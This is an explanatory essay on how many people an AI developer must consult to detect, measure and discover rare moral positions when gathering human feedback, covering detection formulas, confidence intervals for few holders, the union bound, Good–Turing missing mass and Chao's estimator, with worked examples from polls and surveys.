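# How many people must be consulted to estimate the tails of human moral opinion

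## What is being estimated, and why rare positions may count

Developers of AI systems learn what people value largely by asking them. They run surveys, hold interviews and pay people to compare a chatbot's answers, then use the results to train or adjust the system. They can consult only a limited number of people, so some moral positions will have few or no supporters in the group. A moral position here is a judgment about what is right, wrong or permissible that is specific enough for two people to share. The tails of moral opinion include both positions that few people hold and positions held with a strength that few people feel.

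If a developer pays or invites 1,000 people ("raters") to judge AI outputs or moral cases, the group cannot reveal a moral position that none of them holds. When one person in 1,000 holds a position, a random group of 1,000 will contain one holder on average, but there is a 37% chance that it contains none. For a position that one person in 10,000 holds, the chance is 90%. Other positions stay hidden even though a rater holds them, because nobody asked the right question or because the developer lost the answer when it combined the results.

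### From raters to a reward model

That loss happens at a particular point in the process. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) divides the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps. First, raters rank possible answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several raters judged the same answer, the designers then combine their judgments, often by majority. Next, the designers use the resulting choices, called a preference dataset, to train a reward model, which can score any answer roughly as the raters would. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model but learn from the same kind of data.

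A rare position usually disappears when the designers combine the judgments. Suppose a user asks how to get rid of ants, and raters choose between an answer that recommends poison and one that recommends sealing the gaps and leaving the ants alive. One person in 100 thinks killing insects is a serious wrong, and everyone else prefers the poison. With five random raters per question, the objectors will form a majority on about one question in 100,000, so asking more questions of this kind will almost always produce more majorities for the poison.

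Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, note that the major public preference datasets have either one rater per item or a single merged label. They also cite an analysis of two datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. Pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Some of the remaining disagreements concern tone or conciseness rather than morals, but they still reflect real opinion, which a merged label discards.

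The format of the question also loses information. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people often attach conditions to their preferences, such as "not by default, but yes if the user asks", and that a choice between two answers leaves no room for them. Similarly, a yes-or-no question about killing insects can't record the view of someone who accepts killing malarial mosquitoes but not ants.

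Keeping each rater's answers separate and training a model to predict each person is only a limited remedy. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that such models do better for raters who agree with the others, and that having more answers from a rater made no statistically significant difference. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that the models mainly make errors on people with unusual views.

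### Four things to estimate

"What do people think about killing insects?" covers at least four separate questions, and they need very different numbers of people.

One question is whether anybody in the population believes that killing insects is a serious wrong. A single person who sincerely believes this is enough to show that the position exists, and the developer can look for that person deliberately. Jainism, an Indian religion, teaches non-violence towards all living beings, so the developer might find such a person by visiting a Jain temple. Chance matters only when the developer relies on a general pool of raters to reveal which positions exist.

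Another is how common the position is. Its prevalence, *p*, is the share of the population that holds it, and the exact wording matters a great deal. Two American polls come close to the insect position without measuring its prevalence. Dullaghan, Wildeford and Moss, in *US attitudes towards insects*, polled 4,446 people for the think tank Rethink Priorities and found that between 52% and 65%, depending on the insect, thought it could feel pain. In YouGov's *Insects and Bugs* (2024), 14% of 1,148 US adults said they never try to kill an insect they consider harmful to them. But people can believe that ants feel pain and poison them anyway, and they can leave a wasp alone out of fear, or swat it and think they did wrong. *p* is probably far below both polls' figures, but neither poll can show that.

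The developer may also want to find positions that nobody has thought to list. A researcher who assumes that the moral problem with killing insects is their pain will write questions about pain. But the Jain objection does not depend on whether an insect can suffer, as *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* points out. Respondents with that objection would find no answer that fits, however many people were surveyed. Even with open questions, the number of people needed depends on how many unheard positions there are and how rare each one is, which the developer doesn't know.

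Finally, a survey may estimate how strongly people hold a position. Only holders can report this, so the useful sample size is the number of holders, not the number of people interviewed. Pew Research Center's *6 facts about Jains in India* shows how far apart these numbers can be. Jains make up 0.4% of India's population, and Pew's interviewers reached 109 of them in 29,999 face-to-face interviews. A proportional share would have been 120, and the survey was designed to include more than that. Even in this small group, practice varies. 92% are vegetarian, and 67% also avoid root vegetables, because eating the root destroys the whole plant. A random sample of 1,000 Indians would include about four Jains, too few to study such differences. A handful of people with very intense feelings can also swing the average strength.

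### What a random sample can measure

The population is everyone the developer wants to learn about, and the sample is the people it consults. The basic formulas assume independent random draws. Gelman, in *How can a poll of only 1,004 Americans represent 260 million people*, describes these as picking people one at a time, with everyone equally likely to be chosen each time. Raters who recruit their friends break the assumption, since friends tend to think alike.

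The share of holders in a random sample will differ from the true share by luck. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a sample of *n* people it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the sample's share, a distance called the margin of error. If researchers drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. With 1,000 people and an evenly split question, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points and the margin of error is 3.1 points.

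The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. Gelman gives margins of 6 points for 250 people and 1.5 points for 4,000, and considers the larger sample generally a waste of effort because public opinion changes too much from day to day for that precision to be useful.

That advice is sensible for questions that divide the public, like the death penalty, but not for rare positions. If 0.4% of people held the insect position, a sample of 1,000 would give a margin of about 0.39 points, nearly as large as the prevalence itself. The interval would run from roughly zero to 0.8%, so the developer could not tell whether the position had almost no holders or was twice as common as it really is. The formula also becomes unreliable when a sample contains only a few holders.

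The size of the population does not appear in the formula at all, which surprises most people. Strictly there is a correction: one multiplies the standard error by √(1 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample. A teaching page, the University of Michigan's *Sampling Fraction*, works this out for a population of 38,000, and a sample of 800 changes the standard error by only about 1%. For 1,000 people and an evenly split question, the same correction gives these margins:

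| Population | Margin of error (points) |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 2.94 |
| 100,000 | 3.08 |
| 100 million | 3.10 |
| 8 billion | 3.10 |

Each random draw finds a holder of a position with probability *p*, the share of people who hold it, whether the population is a city or the world. A global survey therefore needs no more draws than a city survey to estimate a common opinion, but it can easily miss a rare one that many people hold. Among eight billion people, a position with a prevalence of one in 10,000 has 800,000 holders, and 1,000 random draws will usually miss all of them.

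All of this holds for probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) states that the margin of error does not apply to opt-in samples, whose members chose to join a panel or answer an open invitation. YouGov drew its respondents from an opt-in panel but still reported a margin of 3.5 points. Crowdworkers who sign up to rate chatbot answers are also an opt-in sample. An ascetic who shuns computers has no chance of being selected from an online panel, however large the panel is.

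### What raters are for

Whether a developer should spend money on finding rare positions depends on why it consults people. Coyne distinguishes three roles raters can play, and a small minority fares differently in each.

Raters may simply apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and one of their criteria for choosing raters was that they agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. If this is the raters' role, a rater who objects to the ant poison has made a mistake, unless the designers object too. The developer then needs enough raters to get through the work, and has no reason to look for rare positions.

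Raters may instead provide evidence, and how to treat minority answers then depends on what the evidence is about. If the question is what the community thinks, a position held by 0.4% of its members should appear in the data as 0.4%, and a majority vote that reduces it to zero gives a false result. Coyne therefore recommends recording the proportion of raters on each side for such questions. The developer needs a representative sample and an estimate of prevalence.

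If the question is what is actually right or harmful, the usual reason for consulting many people is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose each rater, independently of the others, has a 60% chance of being right. A majority of five is then right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Under those conditions, a position that almost everyone rejects is almost certainly wrong. But if each rater has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. The theorem also assumes that raters err independently, and people who grew up in the same society often make the same errors. Coyne adds that the people a decision harms may be the only ones able to foresee the harm. A varied pool is more useful than a proportional one for learning about such harms, because the developer needs to hear the position at least once, and its prevalence matters much less.

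On the third model, raters have authority, like a small legislature. Their verdict binds the developer because they are a random, representative group, not because they are likely to be correct. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain the appeal. People disagree about values and no theory settles the disagreement, so whoever chooses an AI's rules risks holding illegitimate power over everyone else. A group with 0.4% of the population would get about four seats in 1,000 and lose nearly every vote. That may be fair if its members win on other issues, but much less so if they always lose. Coyne mentions the view that small groups should have some influence even when their numbers would not earn it. In any case, the members must have had a real chance of selection, because a pool that excludes them does not represent them.

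Coyne uses "majoritarian collapse" for a system that ignores minorities when it is ethically important to consider them. One cause, according to Coyne, is that designers mix the models by trying to represent the public while keeping habits from the extension model, such as removing raters with unusual answers.

### The case for listening, and the case against

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of unpopular opinions in *On Liberty* (1859), in the chapter *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*. He argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, or may be false and still force other people to understand why they believe what they do. Most often, he thought, it contains a part of the truth that the common opinion leaves out. He also argued that on the great open questions of politics the minority view deserves special encouragement, because it stands for interests "in danger of obtaining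 less than [their] share" of attention.

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that most societies, past and present, have been guilty of serious wrongs without knowing it, so ours probably is too. A poll of 1,000 free citizens of ancient Athens would presumably have found very few who objected to slavery.

Rarity is still not a sign of truth. Rare positions often contradict one another, so many of them must be false. Mill admired Rousseau's attack on civilisation for its shock value, but he conceded that the common opinion of the time was nearer the truth than Rousseau's.

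Williams gives a second argument, which avoids this objection and does not rely on cases like slavery, where dissenters were later vindicated. A society's practices could be badly wrong in many different ways. Even if each mistake is unlikely, the chance of at least one can be high. With 100 independent possible mistakes at 1% each, that chance is 63%. This gives a developer a reason to collect rare positions and examine them, but not to believe any of them just because it is rare.

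A harder objection is that some rare positions are abhorrent. The view that it is permissible to enslave members of some ethnic group may be about as common as the view that killing insects is a serious wrong, and the sampling formulas treat the two alike. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a training method meant to reflect the preferences of different countries. The method dampens extreme preferences within a minority's data so that harmful content is not included for the sake of representation. The worry is reasonable, but extremity is a poor guide to harm. A filter based on extremity alone would dampen a Jain's objection to killing insects along with a bigot's defense of slavery.

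It is better to keep measuring opinions separate from deciding whether to act on them. A developer can record that 0.4% of people hold a position and then reject it, and the record at least allows others to question that decision. OpenAI did something like this in 2025, when it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank chatbot answers and compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others, and set some aside on principle or because they were not feasible.

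The exercise concentrated on preferences "shared across the crowd", so it was not a search for rare positions. Its ability to find them was limited by the absolute number of people and by how OpenAI chose them, which included a requirement to read English. OpenAI also listed the group's small size relative to the global population among its limitations, but that ratio matters little, because 1,000 random people would measure an evenly split question about as well for the whole world as for Canada.

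## Calculating the sample for a position that is already known

Measuring the prevalence of a known position to within a fifth of its true value requires consulting about 32 times as many people as finding one person who holds it, however rare the position is.

Suppose the developer has already put the position into words, such as "killing an insect is a serious wrong", and asks each member of a random sample whether they agree. The numbers below assume that people who hold the position are as easy to reach as anyone else and that everyone answers accurately. Real surveys break both assumptions, so the numbers are minimums.

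### Finding one holder

Detection means having at least one holder in the sample. If a share *p* of the population holds the position, a randomly chosen person is a non-holder with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* people chosen independently are all non-holders with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A developer who wants a 95% chance of detection has to bring this probability down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

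Taking natural logarithms of both sides and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a position with a prevalence of 1%, that is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the developer needs 299 people.

| Prevalence | People for a 95% chance of a holder | People for a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.4% | 748 | 1,149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
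| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* is close to 3/*p*. A position ten times rarer takes ten times as many people, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the sample by only about half.

Epidemiologists use the same calculation to look for infections. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that nobody can prove a population is free of a disease without testing every member with a perfect test, so epidemiologists calculate how likely a sample was to miss the disease if it was there. *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* did this for 1,248 stored samples from animals in Thailand. If 0.5% of the animals had carried the virus, a sample of that size would have had a 99.8% chance of including a carrier. At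 0.1% the chance falls to 71%, so finding no carriers would be fairly weak evidence that the virus was rarer than that.

A developer may want to hear a position from two people before taking it seriously, since a single holder could have misread the question. If 1% of people hold the position, a 95% chance of including at least two of them requires a sample of 473, compared with 299 for at least one. Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, offer this calculation to researchers who conduct interviews. They recommend 29 interviews for an 80% chance of hearing a theme at least twice when 10% of people would raise it.

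Braun and Clarke (2016), in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, object that the tool imposes a quantitative logic on exploratory research, and they fear that funders will use it to judge sample sizes. Their objection is reasonable for exploratory work, because a researcher who identifies the themes only while reading the transcripts has no *p* to put into the formula beforehand. It is much weaker when the developer wrote the position down before asking anyone about it.

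### A sample with no holders

If the developer surveys *n* random people and finds no holders, the detection formula can be used to put an upper limit on the position's prevalence. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p* gives the highest prevalence that would still leave a 5% chance of finding nobody. This is approximately 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. With no holders among 1,000 people, the limit is about 0.3%.

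In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) credit the rule to the Canadian statistician Hanley and urge surgeons to use it. They collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. But because the series were small, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 judging by the largest, and 12 in 100 judging by the smallest.

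The rule of three does not use what the developer knew before the survey. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback compare it with a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior (how likely each possible prevalence was thought to be beforehand) and updates it with the survey result. They recommend putting real information into the prior, partly because priors designed to contain no information can give different results. If nobody in a sample of 1,000 holds the position, a prior that treats every prevalence from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an upper limit of 0.30%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.19%.

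They also warn that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can cause errors in later calculations. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people about 500 positions and finds that nobody holds any of them. If it enters the upper limit of 0.3% for each position, it will predict that the average person holds 1.5 of them.

### Intervals for a handful of holders

The usual confidence interval, called the Wald interval, is unreliable when the sample contains few people who hold the position. Its standard error is calculated from the share of the sample that holds the position, so if nobody in the sample does, the standard error is zero. The interval then runs from zero to zero, as if the survey had proved that nobody in the population holds the position.

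Two better intervals avoid this. The Wilson interval contains every prevalence that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the sample's share, where the standard error comes from the prevalence under consideration and not from the sample. With *x* holders among *n* people it is

(*x* + 1.92) / (*n* + 3.84) ± 1.96 √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96) / (*n* + 3.84)

The Clopper–Pearson interval leaves out a prevalence only if it would give less than a 2.5% chance of so many holders, or less than a 2.5% chance of so few. It has no simple formula, but any statistics package will compute it, and it contains the true prevalence at least 95% of the time. For 1,000 people the three compare as follows:

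| Holders found | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 1 | −0.10% to 0.30% | 0.02% to 0.56% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 4 | 0.01% to 0.79% | 0.16% to 1.02% | 0.11% to 1.02% |
| 10 | 0.38% to 1.62% | 0.54% to 1.83% | 0.48% to 1.83% |

(The Clopper–Pearson limit for zero holders is a little above the 0.3% from the rule of three because the interval is two-sided and allows only a 2.5% error at the top.)

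Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often a 95% Wald interval contains the true value. For a prevalence of 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 people but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one holder, which occur about 15% of the time. The interval from such a sample just reaches 0.5% with 591 people but falls just short with 592. A larger sample doesn't reliably fix this, since the figure recovers to 94.8% at 953 people and then drops to 85.2% at 954.

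Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian one based on the Jeffreys prior, for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they prefer a simpler method by Agresti and Coull, which adds two imaginary holders and two imaginary non-holders and then uses the Wald formula. This is good general advice, but with one holder among 1,000, the simpler method still gives an interval that starts below zero. Wilson is therefore the better choice for rare positions, or Clopper–Pearson if the developer needs guaranteed coverage of at least 95%.

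The US National Center for Health Statistics uses Clopper–Pearson intervals to decide which percentages it can publish, as Parker, Talih and Malec (2017) explain in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*. For surveys with complex designs, it uses an adapted version called the Korn–Graubard interval, which CDC's *Health, United States* describes as an improvement on the Wald interval. But the agency's rules are too lenient for rare positions. It can generally publish any percentage above zero if the interval is at most five points wide. If one person in a sample of 1,000 holds a position, the interval is only about half a point wide, so the percentage can be published even though the top of the interval is some 200 times the bottom.

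### Counting holders

For a rare position, it makes more sense to fix the error relative to the prevalence than in percentage points. With a relative error *r* of 0.2, the developer wants to know a 1% position to within a fifth of its value, or between 0.8% and 1.2%. Setting the 95% margin equal to *rp* and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 3.84(1 − *p*) / (*p* *r*²)

*Know your tuberculosis epidemic* uses this formula to plan disease surveys. For a relative error of 20%, the formula gives a sample of 865 people when the prevalence is 10% and 9,508 when it is 1%.

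| Prevalence | At least one holder | At least 30 holders | Prevalence to within a fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 299 | about 3,950 | about 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 39,500 | about 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 395,000 | about 960,000 |

(The columns for one holder and for 30 holders assume a 95% chance of success.)

For a rare position, the formula implies that the expected number of holders in the sample, *np*, must be about 3.84/*r*². Estimating the prevalence to within a fifth of its true value therefore requires about 96 expected holders, and estimating it to within a tenth requires about 384, however rare the position is. Detecting the position requires only three expected holders, so estimating its prevalence to within a fifth takes a sample about 32 times as large.

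So the developer should decide early whether it needs the prevalence at all.

The middle column is for developers who want to learn about the holders themselves, for example how many of those who object to killing insects would make an exception for malarial mosquitoes. The holders are then the whole sample for that question, and Parker and colleagues set 30 as the smallest number on which the health statistics agency will base a percentage. A sample of 3,000 contains 30 holders of a 1% position on average, but nearly half of such samples contain fewer. The developer needs almost 4,000 people for a 95% chance of getting at least 30 holders.

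Even 30 holders are too few to say much about where they live or what else they believe. Tuberculosis surveys have the same difficulty. Undiagnosed tuberculosis affects well below 1% of people in nearly all populations. The surveys therefore typically screen tens of thousands of people and may still find too few cases to identify the groups at highest risk, according to *Know your tuberculosis epidemic*.

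### Several positions at once

A sample large enough to detect one position may be too small to detect every position on a list. Suppose the developer has 100 positions in mind, each with a prevalence of 1%, and consults 299 people. The developer has a 95% chance of detecting any particular position, but should expect to miss about five of the 100.

To be 95% sure of detecting all of them, the developer can use the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. If there are *k* positions, each with a prevalence of at least *p*, the chance of missing one or more is at most *k*(1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

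*n* = ln(0.05/*k*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For 100 positions, each held by 1% of people, the required sample is 757 people. Each tenfold increase in the number of positions adds only about 229 people, so a thousand positions require 986 people and a million require 1,673. The bound also holds when the same people hold several of the positions, as an ascetic who objects to killing insects may also object to eating root vegetables.

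In practice, the length of the list is limited by how many questions respondents are willing to answer. The list also has to be written before the survey starts, so positions that nobody thought to include need different methods.

Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, applies the union bound to the rule of three. When none of *n* people voices any of *k* positions, the upper limit that holds for every position at once is ln(*k*/0.05)/*n*. With 1,000 people and 100 positions, that is 0.76%, compared with 0.3% for a single position. This limit rises with *k*, so Painsky derives another that does not depend on *k*. For 1,000 people, the second limit is about 0.78%, which is lower than the first once there are more than about 120 positions.

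The result requires each person to give exactly one answer, as when a survey asks for the single worst wrong in the world today. At most 100 different answers can then have a prevalence of 1% or more, however many answers exist in total. When people can hold many positions at once, there is no such limit, and the developer has to go back to the union bound.

Sometimes there are too many overlapping groups to list. A developer might ask people to rate from 0 to 10 how wrong three acts are: killing ants, eating meat and lying to spare someone's feelings. It might then want at least one person from every group that makes up 1% of the population and can be defined by a range on each scale, such as people who rate killing ants at 7 or more and eating meat at 3 or less. If people could answer with any decimal number, there would be infinitely many such groups and the union bound would be useless.

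The epsilon-net theorem covers this case. It replaces the number of groups with their VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of people that the groups can divide in every possible way. With ranges on a single scale the dimension is two. A range can include both of two people, either one alone, or neither, but with three people no range can include the lowest and the highest while leaving out the one in between. Ranges on three scales have a dimension of six. Har-Peled and Harb (2022), in *Revisiting Random Points*, state the theorem with explicit constants. A random sample contains someone from every group with at least a share *ε* of the population, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, if its size is at least the larger of

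(4/*ε*) log(2/*δ*) and (8*d*/*ε*) log(8*d*/*ε*)

where *d* is the VC dimension. With *d* = 6, *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, this comes to about 41,000 people using natural logarithms, or 59,000 using logarithms to base 2.

These numbers are very cautious. A scale with only the whole numbers from 0 to 10 has 66 possible ranges, so three scales give 66³, or 287,496, groups. By the union bound, 1,549 people are enough for that many groups. For ordinary survey questions with a few possible answers, counting the groups gives a much smaller sample than using the theorem.

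Mustafa and Varadarajan (2017) survey such results in *Epsilon-approximations and epsilon-nets*. They also cover samples that measure every group's share to within *ε*, rather than just including someone from each group. The size of those samples grows with 1/*ε*², while the size needed for detection grows mainly with 1/*ε*, so measuring shares again takes far more people. Both kinds of sample require some limit on what counts as a group. If any collection of people counted, the people left out of the sample would form a group, and the sample would always miss it.

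### What a survey of 52,000 people can see

*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one of the largest surveys of what people want from AI. In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel, in every US state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Anthropic aimed for about 1,000 people in most states, but got 1,902 in New York and 232 in Alaska.

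If 1% of people hold a view, about 520 of the 51,993 people in the sample would hold it. If the sample were random, the margin of error for that view would be about 0.09 points. Weighting makes the margin somewhat larger. Anthropic wanted similar numbers of people from large and small states, so it had to give people in small states less weight in the national figures, and uneven weights increase the error. The published national margin for an evenly split question is 0.6 points, whereas a random sample of the same size would give 0.43. A random sample of roughly 27,000 people would give the 0.6-point margin, and statisticians call this number the effective sample size. At that size, the margin for a 1% view is about 0.12 points, which is less than a fifth of the view's 1% share.

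The survey is also large enough to detect much rarer views. If one person in 10,000 held a view, the sample would include about five of them, and the chance of finding none is below 1%. Weighting does not in itself change this chance, because it cannot add or remove respondents. The calculation assumes that people who hold the view are as likely as anyone else to join YouGov's panel.

A 1% view would have fewer holders in each state sample. Alaska's sample would contain about two, with a 10% chance of containing none. If it did contain two, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the state would run from 0.1% to 3.1%. New York's sample would contain about 19, too few to measure the view to within a fifth. Measuring it that precisely in all 52 states and territories would take 9,500 people in each, or almost half a million in total. The survey has the same problem with its "integrated users", who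 use AI daily both at work and at home. It reached 2,717 of them, so a 1% view in that group would have about 27 holders.

In its published results, Anthropic did not use the survey to look for rare views. Respondents chose their hopes from a list of 17 and their fears from a list of 20, and every fear on the list worried at least a quarter of them. A sample of 1,000 would have been enough to show that nationally. The extra respondents were mostly useful for comparing states.

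### Does the world need ten million samples?

Some researchers think representing global opinion takes far more people than this. In *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue that no system trained by RLHF can fully represent diverse human values, remain feasible to compute and withstand manipulation all at once. They call this the Alignment Trilemma. They also state that current systems use 1,000 to 10,000 samples, while "true global representation" would take 10 million to 100 million.

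Their own definition of representation does not lead to such a number. Each person assigns a value to an AI's way of behaving, and the system is representative if its estimate of the average value across the population is within *ε* of the truth. This is a population mean, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient sample for estimating one. If everyone's values lie between 0 and 1, the average of a random sample will be within *ε* of the population's average, except with probability *δ*, as long as

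*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Sahoo and colleagues want *ε* below 0.01. With *ε* = 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.001, the formula gives a sample of about 38,000 people. As with the margin of error, the size of the population does not affect the result.

A developer who picks the best of many candidate behaviours may choose one that scored well by luck. The union bound can account for this too. Estimating the average value of a million candidates, all to within 0.01, takes about 107,000 people if each of them rates every candidate. Nobody could rate that many in practice, so the developer would have to spread the ratings over more people or train a model to fill the gaps, but the number of people needed still wouldn't depend on the size of the population.

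*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) proves a result for a more realistic setting, in which the developer sees only randomly drawn pairs of a person and a yes-or-no issue and has to choose a set of collective answers. The number of pairs needed grows with the VC dimension of the available sets of answers and with roughly 1/*ε*². It does not depend on the population's size, which can be infinite. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so it does not give a specific number to compare with 10 million.

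Sahoo and colleagues do not derive their figure of 10 million to 100 million. Elsewhere they give a formula, also without a derivation, under which the number of samples is at least proportional to the population size times the number of possible disturbances, divided by *ε*². With eight billion people, a single disturbance and an *ε* of 0.01, that would be 80 trillion samples, or 10,000 from every person alive, so their figure can't come from this formula.

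A sample in the tens of millions becomes plausible if "global representation" means a separate estimate for each of about a thousand groups, such as the world's larger ethnic and religious communities. Sampling 38,000 people from each group requires 38 million people in total. Keeping the chance of even one failure among the thousand groups at 0.001 raises this to about 73 million. The total depends heavily on the required precision, and about three million people would be enough with an allowed error of 0.05 in each group.

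Rare positions can also require samples of this size. Estimating a prevalence of one in 100,000 to within a fifth of its true value takes about 9.6 million people, and one in a million takes about 96 million. But a definition based on the average does not require measuring positions this rare. If a system treated 1% of humanity as badly as possible while its developer wrongly believed they were perfectly content, the estimated average would be off by only 0.01.

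Sahoo and colleagues also put the error of current systems at around 0.3, with about 1,000 samples, but they acknowledge that they have not tested this empirically. If the figure is right, the number of raters can't be the main reason for it. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 random people would give an error of at most about 0.06, with the same failure probability of 0.001. The rest would have to come from who the raters are and what the developer does with their answers, so adding ten million raters from the same pool would not reduce it. Sahoo and colleagues blame pools of similar raters and methods that favour the majority.

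Their claim about robustness is separate from the question of sample size. They argue that the number of computing operations needed for a system to be both representative and robust for a global population grows as 2^*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions along which situations can vary. With 50 dimensions, that is about 10^15 operations, before the other factors in their formula. They say they prove this, but the paper contains no full proof, and they describe their arguments as "complexity sketches" that may overstate the computation needed in specific cases. Even if the claim is correct, it concerns the work of training a system and checking it against every possible disturbance. A developer who already knew exactly what everyone on Earth thinks would still need the same amount of computation.

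## Estimating how many positions have not been heard

An open question, such as "What do many people do that you think is seriously wrong?", can turn up moral positions that the developer never thought to list. The developer will then want to know how many more remain unheard. The detection formula can't be used to estimate this number because it requires a position's prevalence, which is unknown for positions that nobody has mentioned.

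Ecologists have the same problem when they trap butterflies in a forest. They don't know how many species live there, but they know how many they have caught once, twice, three times and so on, and they can use these counts to estimate how many they haven't caught. The same methods work for moral opinion if the developer treats each position as a species and each answer as a specimen.

### The chance that the next person says something new

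Suppose the developer interviews 1,000 random people, and each of them names one wrong. Some answers come up again and again, but 60 positions come from only one person each, and another 20 come from two. Let *f*₁ be the number of positions that exactly one person voiced and *f*₂ the number that exactly two people voiced. The missing mass is the probability that the next person will voice a position not yet heard, and the Good–Turing estimate of it is

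missing mass ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here that is 60/1,000, or 6%.

This works because any of the 1,000 people could equally well have been the last one interviewed. That person's answer would have been new if none of the other 999 had given it, which is true of 60 of the 1,000 people. So the last interview had a 6% chance of producing a new answer, and the next one has almost the same chance. This reasoning requires no assumptions about how many positions exist or how common they are. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (Favaro and Naulet, 2023) traces the estimate to the work of Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s.

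The estimate assumes random draws. If respondents recruit their friends, rare positions will tend to turn up in pairs, which makes *f*₁ and the estimate too low. If the sample consists of volunteers, the 6% applies only to the next volunteer. Errors and jokes are often one-off answers, so they inflate *f*₁ and the estimate.

The standard error of the estimate is approximately

√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁/*n*) + 2*f*₂) / *n*

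which is about one percentage point in the example, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 4% to 8%. Better estimators exist, but the gain is modest. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, had a genetic algorithm search for formulas with a smaller error. The formulas it found had about 80% of the mean squared error of Good–Turing. Since that error shrinks roughly in proportion to the sample size, interviewing 25% more people would help about as much.

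When each person can name several wrongs, *f*₁/*n* estimates the average number of new positions the next person will add. The chance that they add at least one can be lower than this, because one unusual person may add three at once.

### How many positions are missing

A missing mass of 6% could consist of 60 positions, each held by one person in 1,000, or of 60,000 positions, each held by one person in a million. The Good–Turing estimate is the same in both cases, so the developer also needs *f*₂ to say anything about the number of unheard positions.

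Anne Chao, a statistician, devised the usual estimate, which is a lower bound:

unheard positions ≥ *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

With 60 positions voiced once and 20 voiced twice, that is 3,600/40, or 90.

The formula assumes that all rare positions are equally common. If each has an average of *m* holders per 1,000 people, the numbers of positions that come up zero times, once and twice follow a Poisson distribution. The ratio of *f*₁ to the number of unheard positions is then *m*, and so is the ratio of 2*f*₂ to *f*₁. In the example, *m* is 40/60, or two-thirds, so each rare position has a prevalence of about one in 1,500, and 60 ÷ ⅔ = 90 positions went unheard. If some positions are rarer than others, the rarest are missed most often, and the true number will be higher than 90.

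The survey gives no corresponding upper bound. A million more positions, each held by one person on Earth, would leave its results unchanged. The lower bound is itself an estimate and can exceed the true number by chance. In this example, the usual 95% interval runs from about 45 to 180.

Chao, Colwell and colleagues (2009), in *Sufficient sampling for asymptotic minimum species richness estimators*, estimate how much more sampling it would take to find the species that the bound implies. With 90 unheard positions, each with a prevalence of one in 1,500, the developer should expect to hear half of them after another 1,500 × ln 2, or about 1,040, interviews, 90% after about 3,450, and 99% after about 6,900. These numbers are also minimums, because any rarer positions will take longer to hear.

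### Forecasting what more interviews would find

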